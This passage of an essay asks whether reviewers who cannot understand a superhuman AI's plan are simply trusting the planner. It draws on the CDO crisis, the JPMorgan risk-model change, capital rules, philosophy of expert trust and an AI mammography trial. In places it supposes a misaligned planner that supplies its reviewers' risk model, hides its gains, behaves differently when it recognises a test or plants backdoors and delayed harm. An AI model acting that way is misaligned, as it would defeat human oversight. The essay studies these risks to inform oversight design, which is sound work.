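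Investors could check the order of payment and the rating, but most took it on trust that mortgages in different regions would rarely fail together. So did many finance professionals. Wing Chau, whose firms managed CDOs, told the commission that he had relied on the rating agencies. Michael Lamont, who had helped run Deutsche Bank's CDO business, said it wasn't his job to decide whether the agencies' models made the right assumptions.

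When house prices fell, borrowers defaulted in large numbers across the country. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the two largest rating agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, began cutting the vast majority of their triple-A ratings on these securities to junk in July 2007. CDOs had cost financial institutions about $542 billion by 2009.

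The managers, banks and rating agencies that produced CDOs earned fees that grew with the amount they sold. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations blamed the bad ratings partly on poor models, but also on the agencies' desire for market share and on pressure from the banks. The weaker slices were increasingly bought by other CDOs. One banker said that since nobody would buy them, "we created the investor". Even without a model, investors could have asked who was paying for the ratings and who was buying the weaker slices.

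But the planners do not seem to have been deceiving everyone, because they believed their own models. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS arranged many CDOs, kept slices they considered the safest, and suffered some of the largest losses. Another reviewer who used the same assumptions would have added little protection, as with the five AI reviewers who shared a blind spot.

### Bad loans that buyers cannot find

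A dishonest seller who knew which loans were bad could have done worse by deliberately arranging them across the bundles. Arora, Barak and colleagues (2010) proved in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* that such a seller can make the pattern computationally infeasible to find, even for buyers who know exactly what is in every bundle. The proof relies on a widely held assumption about a problem in computer science.

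Arora, Barak and colleagues open their slides for *Computational Intractability and Asymmetric Information in Financial Derivatives* with a hypothetical contract in which the seller will pay $1 million if the Dow Jones stock index a year from now matches the first five digits of a factor of a certain 10,000-digit number. A seller who made the number by multiplying two large primes knows which index values would trigger the payment. A buyer would have to factor the number to find out, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time.

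They then show that much more ordinary contracts can pose a similar difficulty. Boing Boing (2009) describes their example of a seller who builds 1,000 CDOs from 1,000 classes of mortgage and knows that a few of the classes are bad. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 100 classes are bad, that each CDO contains 100 classes, and that its top slice loses money only if more than 25 of them are bad. If the seller assigns classes at random, a CDO will contain about ten bad ones, and the chance of more than 25 is less than one in a million.

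Now suppose the seller puts 30 bad classes in each of 50 CDOs and spreads the rest evenly. The top slices of those 50 will all lose money, so a buyer who picks one of the 1,000 at random has a one-in-twenty chance of a loss. The buyer knows that 100 classes are bad, but not which. The only clue is that 50 of the CDOs share more classes with one another than they should. There are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 CDOs from 1,000, so nobody could check them all.

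The theorem depends on there being no good shortcut to trying every combination. Computer scientists call the task of finding an unusually connected group in a network the *densest subgraph* problem. Arora and colleagues assume that when somebody has hidden such a group in an otherwise random network, no feasible method can tell that it is there. Most specialists find this plausible, but nobody has proved it. The theorem about undetectable backdoors makes the same kind of claim about trained classifiers and relies on a different unproved assumption.

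Under these conditions, a buyer's opinion of a CDO depends on their opinion of its seller. A buyer who suspects tampering has to offer less for every top slice, even those from honest sellers. Economists had usually argued that derivatives reduce the harm done when sellers know more than buyers, because sellers can keep the part whose value depends most on what they know. Arora and colleagues showed that derivatives can also increase that harm.

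One early objection to the paper was that computers often solve problems that are officially "hard", because the label describes the worst cases. Healthy Algorithms' *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge* replies that the paper does not rely on worst cases. That is right, but the paper's assumption is about how quickly the work grows as the number of CDOs increases, so it doesn't establish that a good computer would fail on any particular set of 1,000.

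Applying the theorem to the 2008 crisis is harder. It requires a seller who knows which loans are bad and issues many overlapping bundles, whereas the commission traced the losses to mortgages that failed together and models that missed this. Sellers also had little reason to hide bad loans this way when many buyers were relying on the ratings. And buyers could prevent the trick, even if they couldn't detect it, by insisting that someone else assign the loans to bundles at random. Reviewers of a superhuman plan can't have its parts arranged at random, because they need the planner's judgment about how the parts fit together.

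### A risk limit with an adjustable gauge

In early 2012, traders in JPMorgan's chief investment office held such large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts, that rivals called one trader the "London Whale". The bank lost at least $6.2 billion. It was the world's largest derivatives dealer, and according to a Senate report quoted in beSpacific's *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), it had consistently presented itself as an expert in managing risk.

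The bank limited the office's *value at risk*, an estimate of how much it could lose on all but its worst days. If the figure is $100 million at the 95% level, the office should lose more than that on only one trading day in twenty. The office exceeded its limit in January 2012. Later that month the bank adopted a new model for calculating the estimate, which cut the figure by about half, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The traders had not sold half of their positions, and they went on to buy more.

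The office broke its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of the year. Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013) quotes the subcommittee's finding that the bank "largely ignored" these breaches or ended them by raising the limit. The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, received reports of breaches but did not pursue them.

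Managers could see how large the positions were, how often the office broke its limits, and that its estimated risk had halved almost overnight. The regulator saw less. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the bank left data about the portfolio out of routine reports and did not tell the regulator when the portfolio tripled in early 2012. Managers and the regulator both trusted that the new model was more accurate. The traders and analysts who had complained that the old model was too cautious gained room to keep trading. The bank also stood to gain. *JP Morgan manipulated VAR and CRM models at London whale unit* reports that the changes were part of an effort to reduce the capital the bank had to hold. A unit that had broken its risk limit was asking for a new way to measure its risk, which was reason for suspicion even to someone who understood neither model.

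This is a serious problem for the idea of limiting a plan without understanding how it works. The proof that a controller could never overfill a tank assumed that the gauge was accurate. JPMorgan had a risk limit, but the people subject to it helped choose how the risk was measured. If a superhuman planner supplies the model that reviewers use to measure its plan's risk, the reviewers are still trusting the planner.

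### Rules that do not require understanding

Capital requirements are one way regulators protect people from finance that nobody outside a firm understands. They make a bank's owners put up some of the money it lends. A bank that funds £100 of loans with £8 from its owners and £92 of borrowing can lose £8 to fraud, a bad model or bad luck before its lenders lose anything.

Conflict-of-interest rules prohibit certain deals because of who would profit from them. Enron had such a rule, and enforcing it would have prevented Fastow's partnerships. Instead, the board approved three exemptions and tried to replace the rule with case-by-case reviews, which required the knowledge and effort that the rule made unnecessary. In 2002, the subcommittee recommended that boards prohibit such deals.

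*Liability* holds people responsible for the harm they cause. The Department of Justice drew on the Powers inquiry in its criminal complaint against Fastow, and a court later sentenced him to six years in prison. His punishment may have deterred others, but thousands of Enron's employees had already lost their jobs.

*Position limits* cap the size of a bet. A limit on the face value of JPMorgan's contracts would have been cruder than value at risk, because two contracts of equal size can carry very different risks. But the traders could not have met that limit by changing a model. MLex's *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reported that, after the losses, the subcommittee urged regulators to make banks identify their large internal derivatives portfolios and regularly test whether their hedges worked.

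Andrew Haldane, then responsible for financial stability at the Bank of England, made the best-known case for simple financial rules at a conference of central bankers in August 2012. His paper with Vasileios Madouros, *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), is named after a dog's ability to catch a frisbee without knowing any physics. The dog runs so that its angle of gaze to the frisbee stays roughly constant. Haldane and Madouros argued that regulators should look for similarly simple rules. International rules on bank capital had grown from 30 pages in 1988 to more than 600, and large banks were using their own models to calculate how much capital they needed.

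Mondo Visione's *The Dog And The Frisbee* (2012) summarises some of Haldane's reasons. Complex rules are very expensive to apply, encourage people to focus on satisfying them, and often depend on models that predict badly because they fit past data too closely. Haldane compared about 100 large banks and found that a simple pre-crisis ratio of capital to total assets was a better predictor of bank failure than the official ratio, which adjusted assets for risk. NBR's *Regulators are fighting fires with fire* (2012) quotes his conclusion that "you do not fight complexity with complexity".

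Kwak (2012) describes the opposing view, that a complicated world needs complicated rules. Simple rules can encourage risk-taking. Suppose a bank must hold £4 of capital for every £100 of assets, whatever the assets are. Government bonds and speculative loans then require the same capital, so a bank that wants higher returns has a reason to choose the loans. A rule that adjusts for risk removes that incentive, but regulators then have to trust somebody's estimate of the risk. If the rule counts triple-A securities at a fifth of their value, an overgenerous triple-A rating cuts the capital required for £100 of securities from £4 to 80p.

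Interviewing Haldane for the Atlanta Fed's *2013 Financial Markets Conference* (2013), Paula Tkac described his ideal as simple rules with a fair amount of discretion for regulators. That discretion would let regulators act when a bank obeyed a rule in a dangerous way, but they would have to notice the danger first. Another compromise is to use a simple limit alongside a risk-adjusted one, since a bank would then have to find a way around both.

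### Planners who were only human

The planners in these cases were no more intelligent than their reviewers. Enron's directors could have followed Fastow's deals with a few more hours' work, and Powers's team reconstructed many of them in three months, even though Fastow refused to be interviewed. Investigators might study a superhuman plan for years without discovering how it worked. So the cases show how review can fail even when reviewers are able to understand a plan, but not how much worse it would do when they are unable to.

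These cases are also a biased sample, because official inquiries study disasters, not the many complicated deals that boards approve without fully understanding them and that turn out well. So we can't use them to estimate how often such approvals go wrong. A warning sign may also look more useful in hindsight than it was, because investigators rarely count the harmless deals that had the same feature.

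Fastow also had a career and his freedom to lose, and neither he nor the traders at JPMorgan could stop the courts or regulators from acting afterwards. Their ability to act didn't prevent the losses, but it limited how long the deals could continue and let others learn from them. That protection would disappear if a plan put its planner beyond anyone's control.

These cases suggest that reviewers who can't follow a plan can still make useful checks. In each one, they could have asked who would profit, who would bear the losses, and whether somebody had changed a limit after breaking it. But these warning signs were visible partly because people were approving the plans anyway, so nobody had much reason to hide them. A superhuman planner that expected such questions could propose a plan from which it appeared to gain nothing. A ban on conflicts of interest would be harder to get around, because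 it doesn't depend on reviewers noticing anything suspicious. But reviewers could apply such a ban to an AI system only if they knew what the system wanted.

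## Does the argument rule out too much?

People often rely on things they don't understand without anything going wrong, and official inquiries don't cover those cases. Chess players study moves from programs that far outplay them. Biologists work with protein structures that AlphaFold predicts, though nobody can follow how it arrives at them. Doctors prescribe lithium even though neither they nor researchers can explain why it works, an example that *Black-box assisted medical decisions* (Chan, 2023) credits to the philosopher Alex John London. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases that were impractical to check by hand.

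If approving something without understanding it always meant trusting its source, all of these people would be trusting their sources too. Yet they don't seem to be acting rashly. So either the argument is wrong, or the kind of trust it describes is often harmless.

The computer proof of the four-color theorem is the easiest case to explain. Mathematicians could read the program and write their own to repeat its work, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier checked a version of the proof with a small proof checker. As with Fermat's Last Theorem, people could verify the result without reading every step.

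### Believing an expert

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) listed things he believed without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car needed its carburettor rebuilt. He argued that such beliefs can be rational. A patient may have good reasons to think that a cardiologist has good reasons for a diagnosis, even if the patient couldn't follow the cardiologist's reasons.

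According to Hardwig, the patient only has evidence that the cardiologist knows what she is talking about, not evidence for the diagnosis itself. Learning about the cardiologist does not strengthen the medical case for the diagnosis. In the terms used here, the patient is trusting her. Hardwig thought this was usually wiser than insisting on judging everything personally, which would lead to cruder and less reliable beliefs.

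He made an exception for laymen who have reason to think that an expert is lying or has a stake in the outcome. Such suspicions matter less to the expert's colleagues, who can test the argument themselves and will detect a biased peer. Suspecting that a planner is misaligned falls under this exception, and a superhuman planner has no human colleagues who could detect the misalignment.

Experts also depend on one another. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. The team then searched more than two million pictures and found 47 of the events it wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was calculated, but somebody in the team did. One author expected another group to produce a considerably better measurement within three years, which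 might have exposed a mistake.

Hardwig says a chain of appeals to authority is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. For a superhuman plan, the planner may be the only one who does.

### When reliability can replace understanding

Scientists may already be relying on AI without the usual grounds for trust. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) describes the usual view that scientists may rely on an instrument they don't understand if somebody else understands it, takes responsibility for it and can be trusted. But nobody fully understands how some AI systems reach their results, and the systems can't take responsibility for those results, so Koskinen considers scientists' reliance on them blind.

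*Of opaque oracles* replies that scientists can depend on AlphaFold 2 even if nobody understands it, provided that convincing tests show it is reliable and trustworthy researchers carried them out properly. Scientists still have to trust the testers, but not AlphaFold 2 itself. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) goes further and counts AlphaFold's predictions as scientific knowledge even when nobody has tested them in the laboratory. That seems reasonable for a protein much like those already tested, but less so for a very unusual one.

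Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, had already defended a similar view of computer simulations, which take too many steps for anyone to follow. They borrowed the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a reliable espresso machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck. Customers can judge whether a machine is reliable without knowing how it works.

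Researchers can show that a simulation is reliable by comparing it with measurements, checking whether very different models agree with it, and reviewing its past successes and failures. They can also ask experts, though Durán and Formanek consider an expert's opinion weak support by itself. Durán and Formanek also want reasons to trust each of these methods, and admit that they can't say where the chain of reasons ends. This is the trust regress again, but it is less worrying because nobody expects a thermometer to deliberately hide a simulation's errors.

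A good score can still mislead people about what a system has learned. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) describes a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It was about 95% accurate. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had first found a real pattern. But Durán argues that they still had no justification for believing that somebody was a criminal because of their face. The two groups of photographs might have differed for some other reason.

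He also thinks reliability is more than a good record. A reliable method would give mostly true answers across the whole range of cases where people might use it, including ones that haven't come up yet.

Others ask for more than reliability when lives are at stake. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, consider a doctor who uses an opaque AI system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return. The doctor has evidence that the system is reliable, but it might be malfunctioning this time, and he has no way to check. They conclude that even if the prediction is right, he is lucky and doesn't know that it is right. That may be so, but he can have good reason to use the system without that knowledge. If it makes fewer mistakes than he would, his patients are better off when he uses it.

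Chan objects that doctors owe their patients explanations. He would allow opaque systems only for patients in desperate situations, or where doctors can confirm the result independently, as a writer can with a spellchecker. London is more worried that patients suffer when people value explanations above "careful, empirical validation", a warning quoted in *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?*

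### A trial with 106,000 women

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening provided this kind of validation. It randomly divided 105,934 women into two groups (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*). In one group, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays, as is standard. In the other, AI software decided whether one or two radiologists should read the X-rays, and helped them spot cancers.

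The trial tested the software without anyone having to explain how it recognised a tumour. Researchers randomly assigned women to have their X-rays read with or without AI, so the two groups were otherwise alike on average. Any difference too large to be chance must therefore have come from the reading. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so the higher detection rate did not come from flagging more healthy women.

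To work out these percentages, the researchers also had to count the cancers that screening had missed, meaning those that doctors found before the next screening or within two years of a woman's last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could easily be chance, but the researchers only had to show that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%. Their results were compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so AI met that standard.

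A hospital can now be confident about using the software to screen women because of the outcomes in the trial. It doesn't need to judge the software's aims, provided the software keeps working as it did then. So people can sometimes verify a plan they can't model by measuring its effects. The argument wrongly assumes that understanding a plan is the only way to avoid trusting its planner.

Radiologists still read every woman's X-rays in the trial, so it did not test how well the software would do alone. The trial also would not have revealed a backdoor that only an altered image could trigger.

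### Why a pivotal act is harder to test

The researchers could repeat the same procedure many times, and about 53,000 women had screening with AI. If a disaster never happens in 53,000 independent cases, we can be 95% confident that it happens in fewer than about one case in 18,000. (The rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of cases.) We can't estimate the risk of a plan to burn all the world's GPUs this way, because there are no cases to count.

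In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano agrees that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks people exaggerate what follows from this, because developers can still learn from earlier experiments and failures. This matters because a pivotal act may depend on methods that people can test separately. But Christiano also says that nothing will force developers to fix what they find, because they can probably build valuable products without solving alignment.

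The trial was also safe to run. A mistake with one woman's X-rays could be terrible for her, but it could not hurt the other women in the trial. The missed cancers showed up within a couple of years, and if the results had been bad, the hospitals could have gone back to using two radiologists. A chess player who follows a program's advice risks even less, and learns whether the advice was good by the end of the game.

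Finally, nothing would have led the software to treat women in the trial differently from later patients. The figure of one in 18,000 depends on this, and a similar figure would be weak evidence about a planner that could recognise a test.

People don't need all of these advantages every time. They can take a chess program's advice without a trial because they have little to lose, and they can accept a risky operation because surgeons have done it thousands of times. But if a planner might behave differently when the stakes are high, a long record isn't enough to justify accepting a plan whose possible harm is unlimited. Reviewers then need a limit on what the plan can do, like the one on the detached garage.

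### Would aliens be any safer?

Almost none of this argument is specific to machines. In an online exchange about handing all technical and strategic work to AI systems, one participant asked whether handing it to aliens, or to another group of people, would also be fatal unless somebody had completely solved the problem of aligning a superintelligence. The reply was that it would be fatal with aliens, and that with humans it would depend on the details.

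The discussion concerned the danger of "slop", work that looks fine on a quick review but isn't. People would have to tell slop from good work and make sure that the agents the aliens built, and the agents those agents built, stayed aligned. The person who replied thought that anyone who could do both would already have solved the core of the alignment problem.

The reply did not say which details matter with humans. One is probably that people need much the same things to live, so an engineer who poisons the river may have to drink from it. Another is that other people can learn the same work and find the mistakes. Parents hand the world over to their children without proof that the children will share their values, but they do it gradually and know a great deal about children.

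People would know almost nothing about aliens at first, but they could give the aliens small jobs where failure would do little damage, and learn from the results. So the claim that aliens would be fatal is plausible if people handed over everything at once, but too strong if they could go slowly.

### A vaccine programme designed by AI

A narrower version of the argument survives these examples. Approving a plan amounts to trusting its planner if the reviewers can't predict whether it will cause a catastrophe, can't find out by testing it safely, and have no other way to limit the damage. A test counts only if the planner can't design the plan to do well in the test and badly afterwards.

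Many plans would fall between breast screening and a pivotal act. Suppose an AI system designs a vaccination programme for a country of 60 million people. It proposes a new vaccine whose workings its reviewers can't explain, and recommends who should get it first.

The reviewers can have an ordinary company make the vaccine, and doctors can give it to 20,000 volunteers and a placebo to 20,000 more. If the disease is common enough, the reviewers will soon see whether the vaccine prevents it. If none of the vaccinated volunteers suffers a particular serious harm, they can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about one person in 6,700. That would still allow nearly 9,000 cases of the harm across the country, so they would also want to vaccinate people in stages and watch for problems.

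Reviewers can check the order of vaccination by simulation. Durán and Formanek describe researchers who compared two very different models of an epidemic, one representing individual people in Italy and the other based on how populations move between regions. If models like these agreed that vaccinating schoolchildren first would save the most lives, the reviewers would have a reason independent of the planner to believe it. The models could still share a mistake, but the reviewers could change the order if the early results were poor.

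So reviewers could verify a good deal of this programme, but a trial lasting a few months could not rule out harm that appears ten years later. The same is true of a vaccine from a human company, but the company probably wouldn't know how to cause such delayed harm on purpose. A superhuman planner might know how, so on this point the reviewers would be trusting it. If the disease were killing thousands of people a day, they might reasonably accept that risk.

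They could reduce how much depends on that trust by giving half the country a vaccine from an unrelated source. They should also refuse any vaccine that spreads from person to person, because even a small trial could reach the whole population and nobody could stop it.
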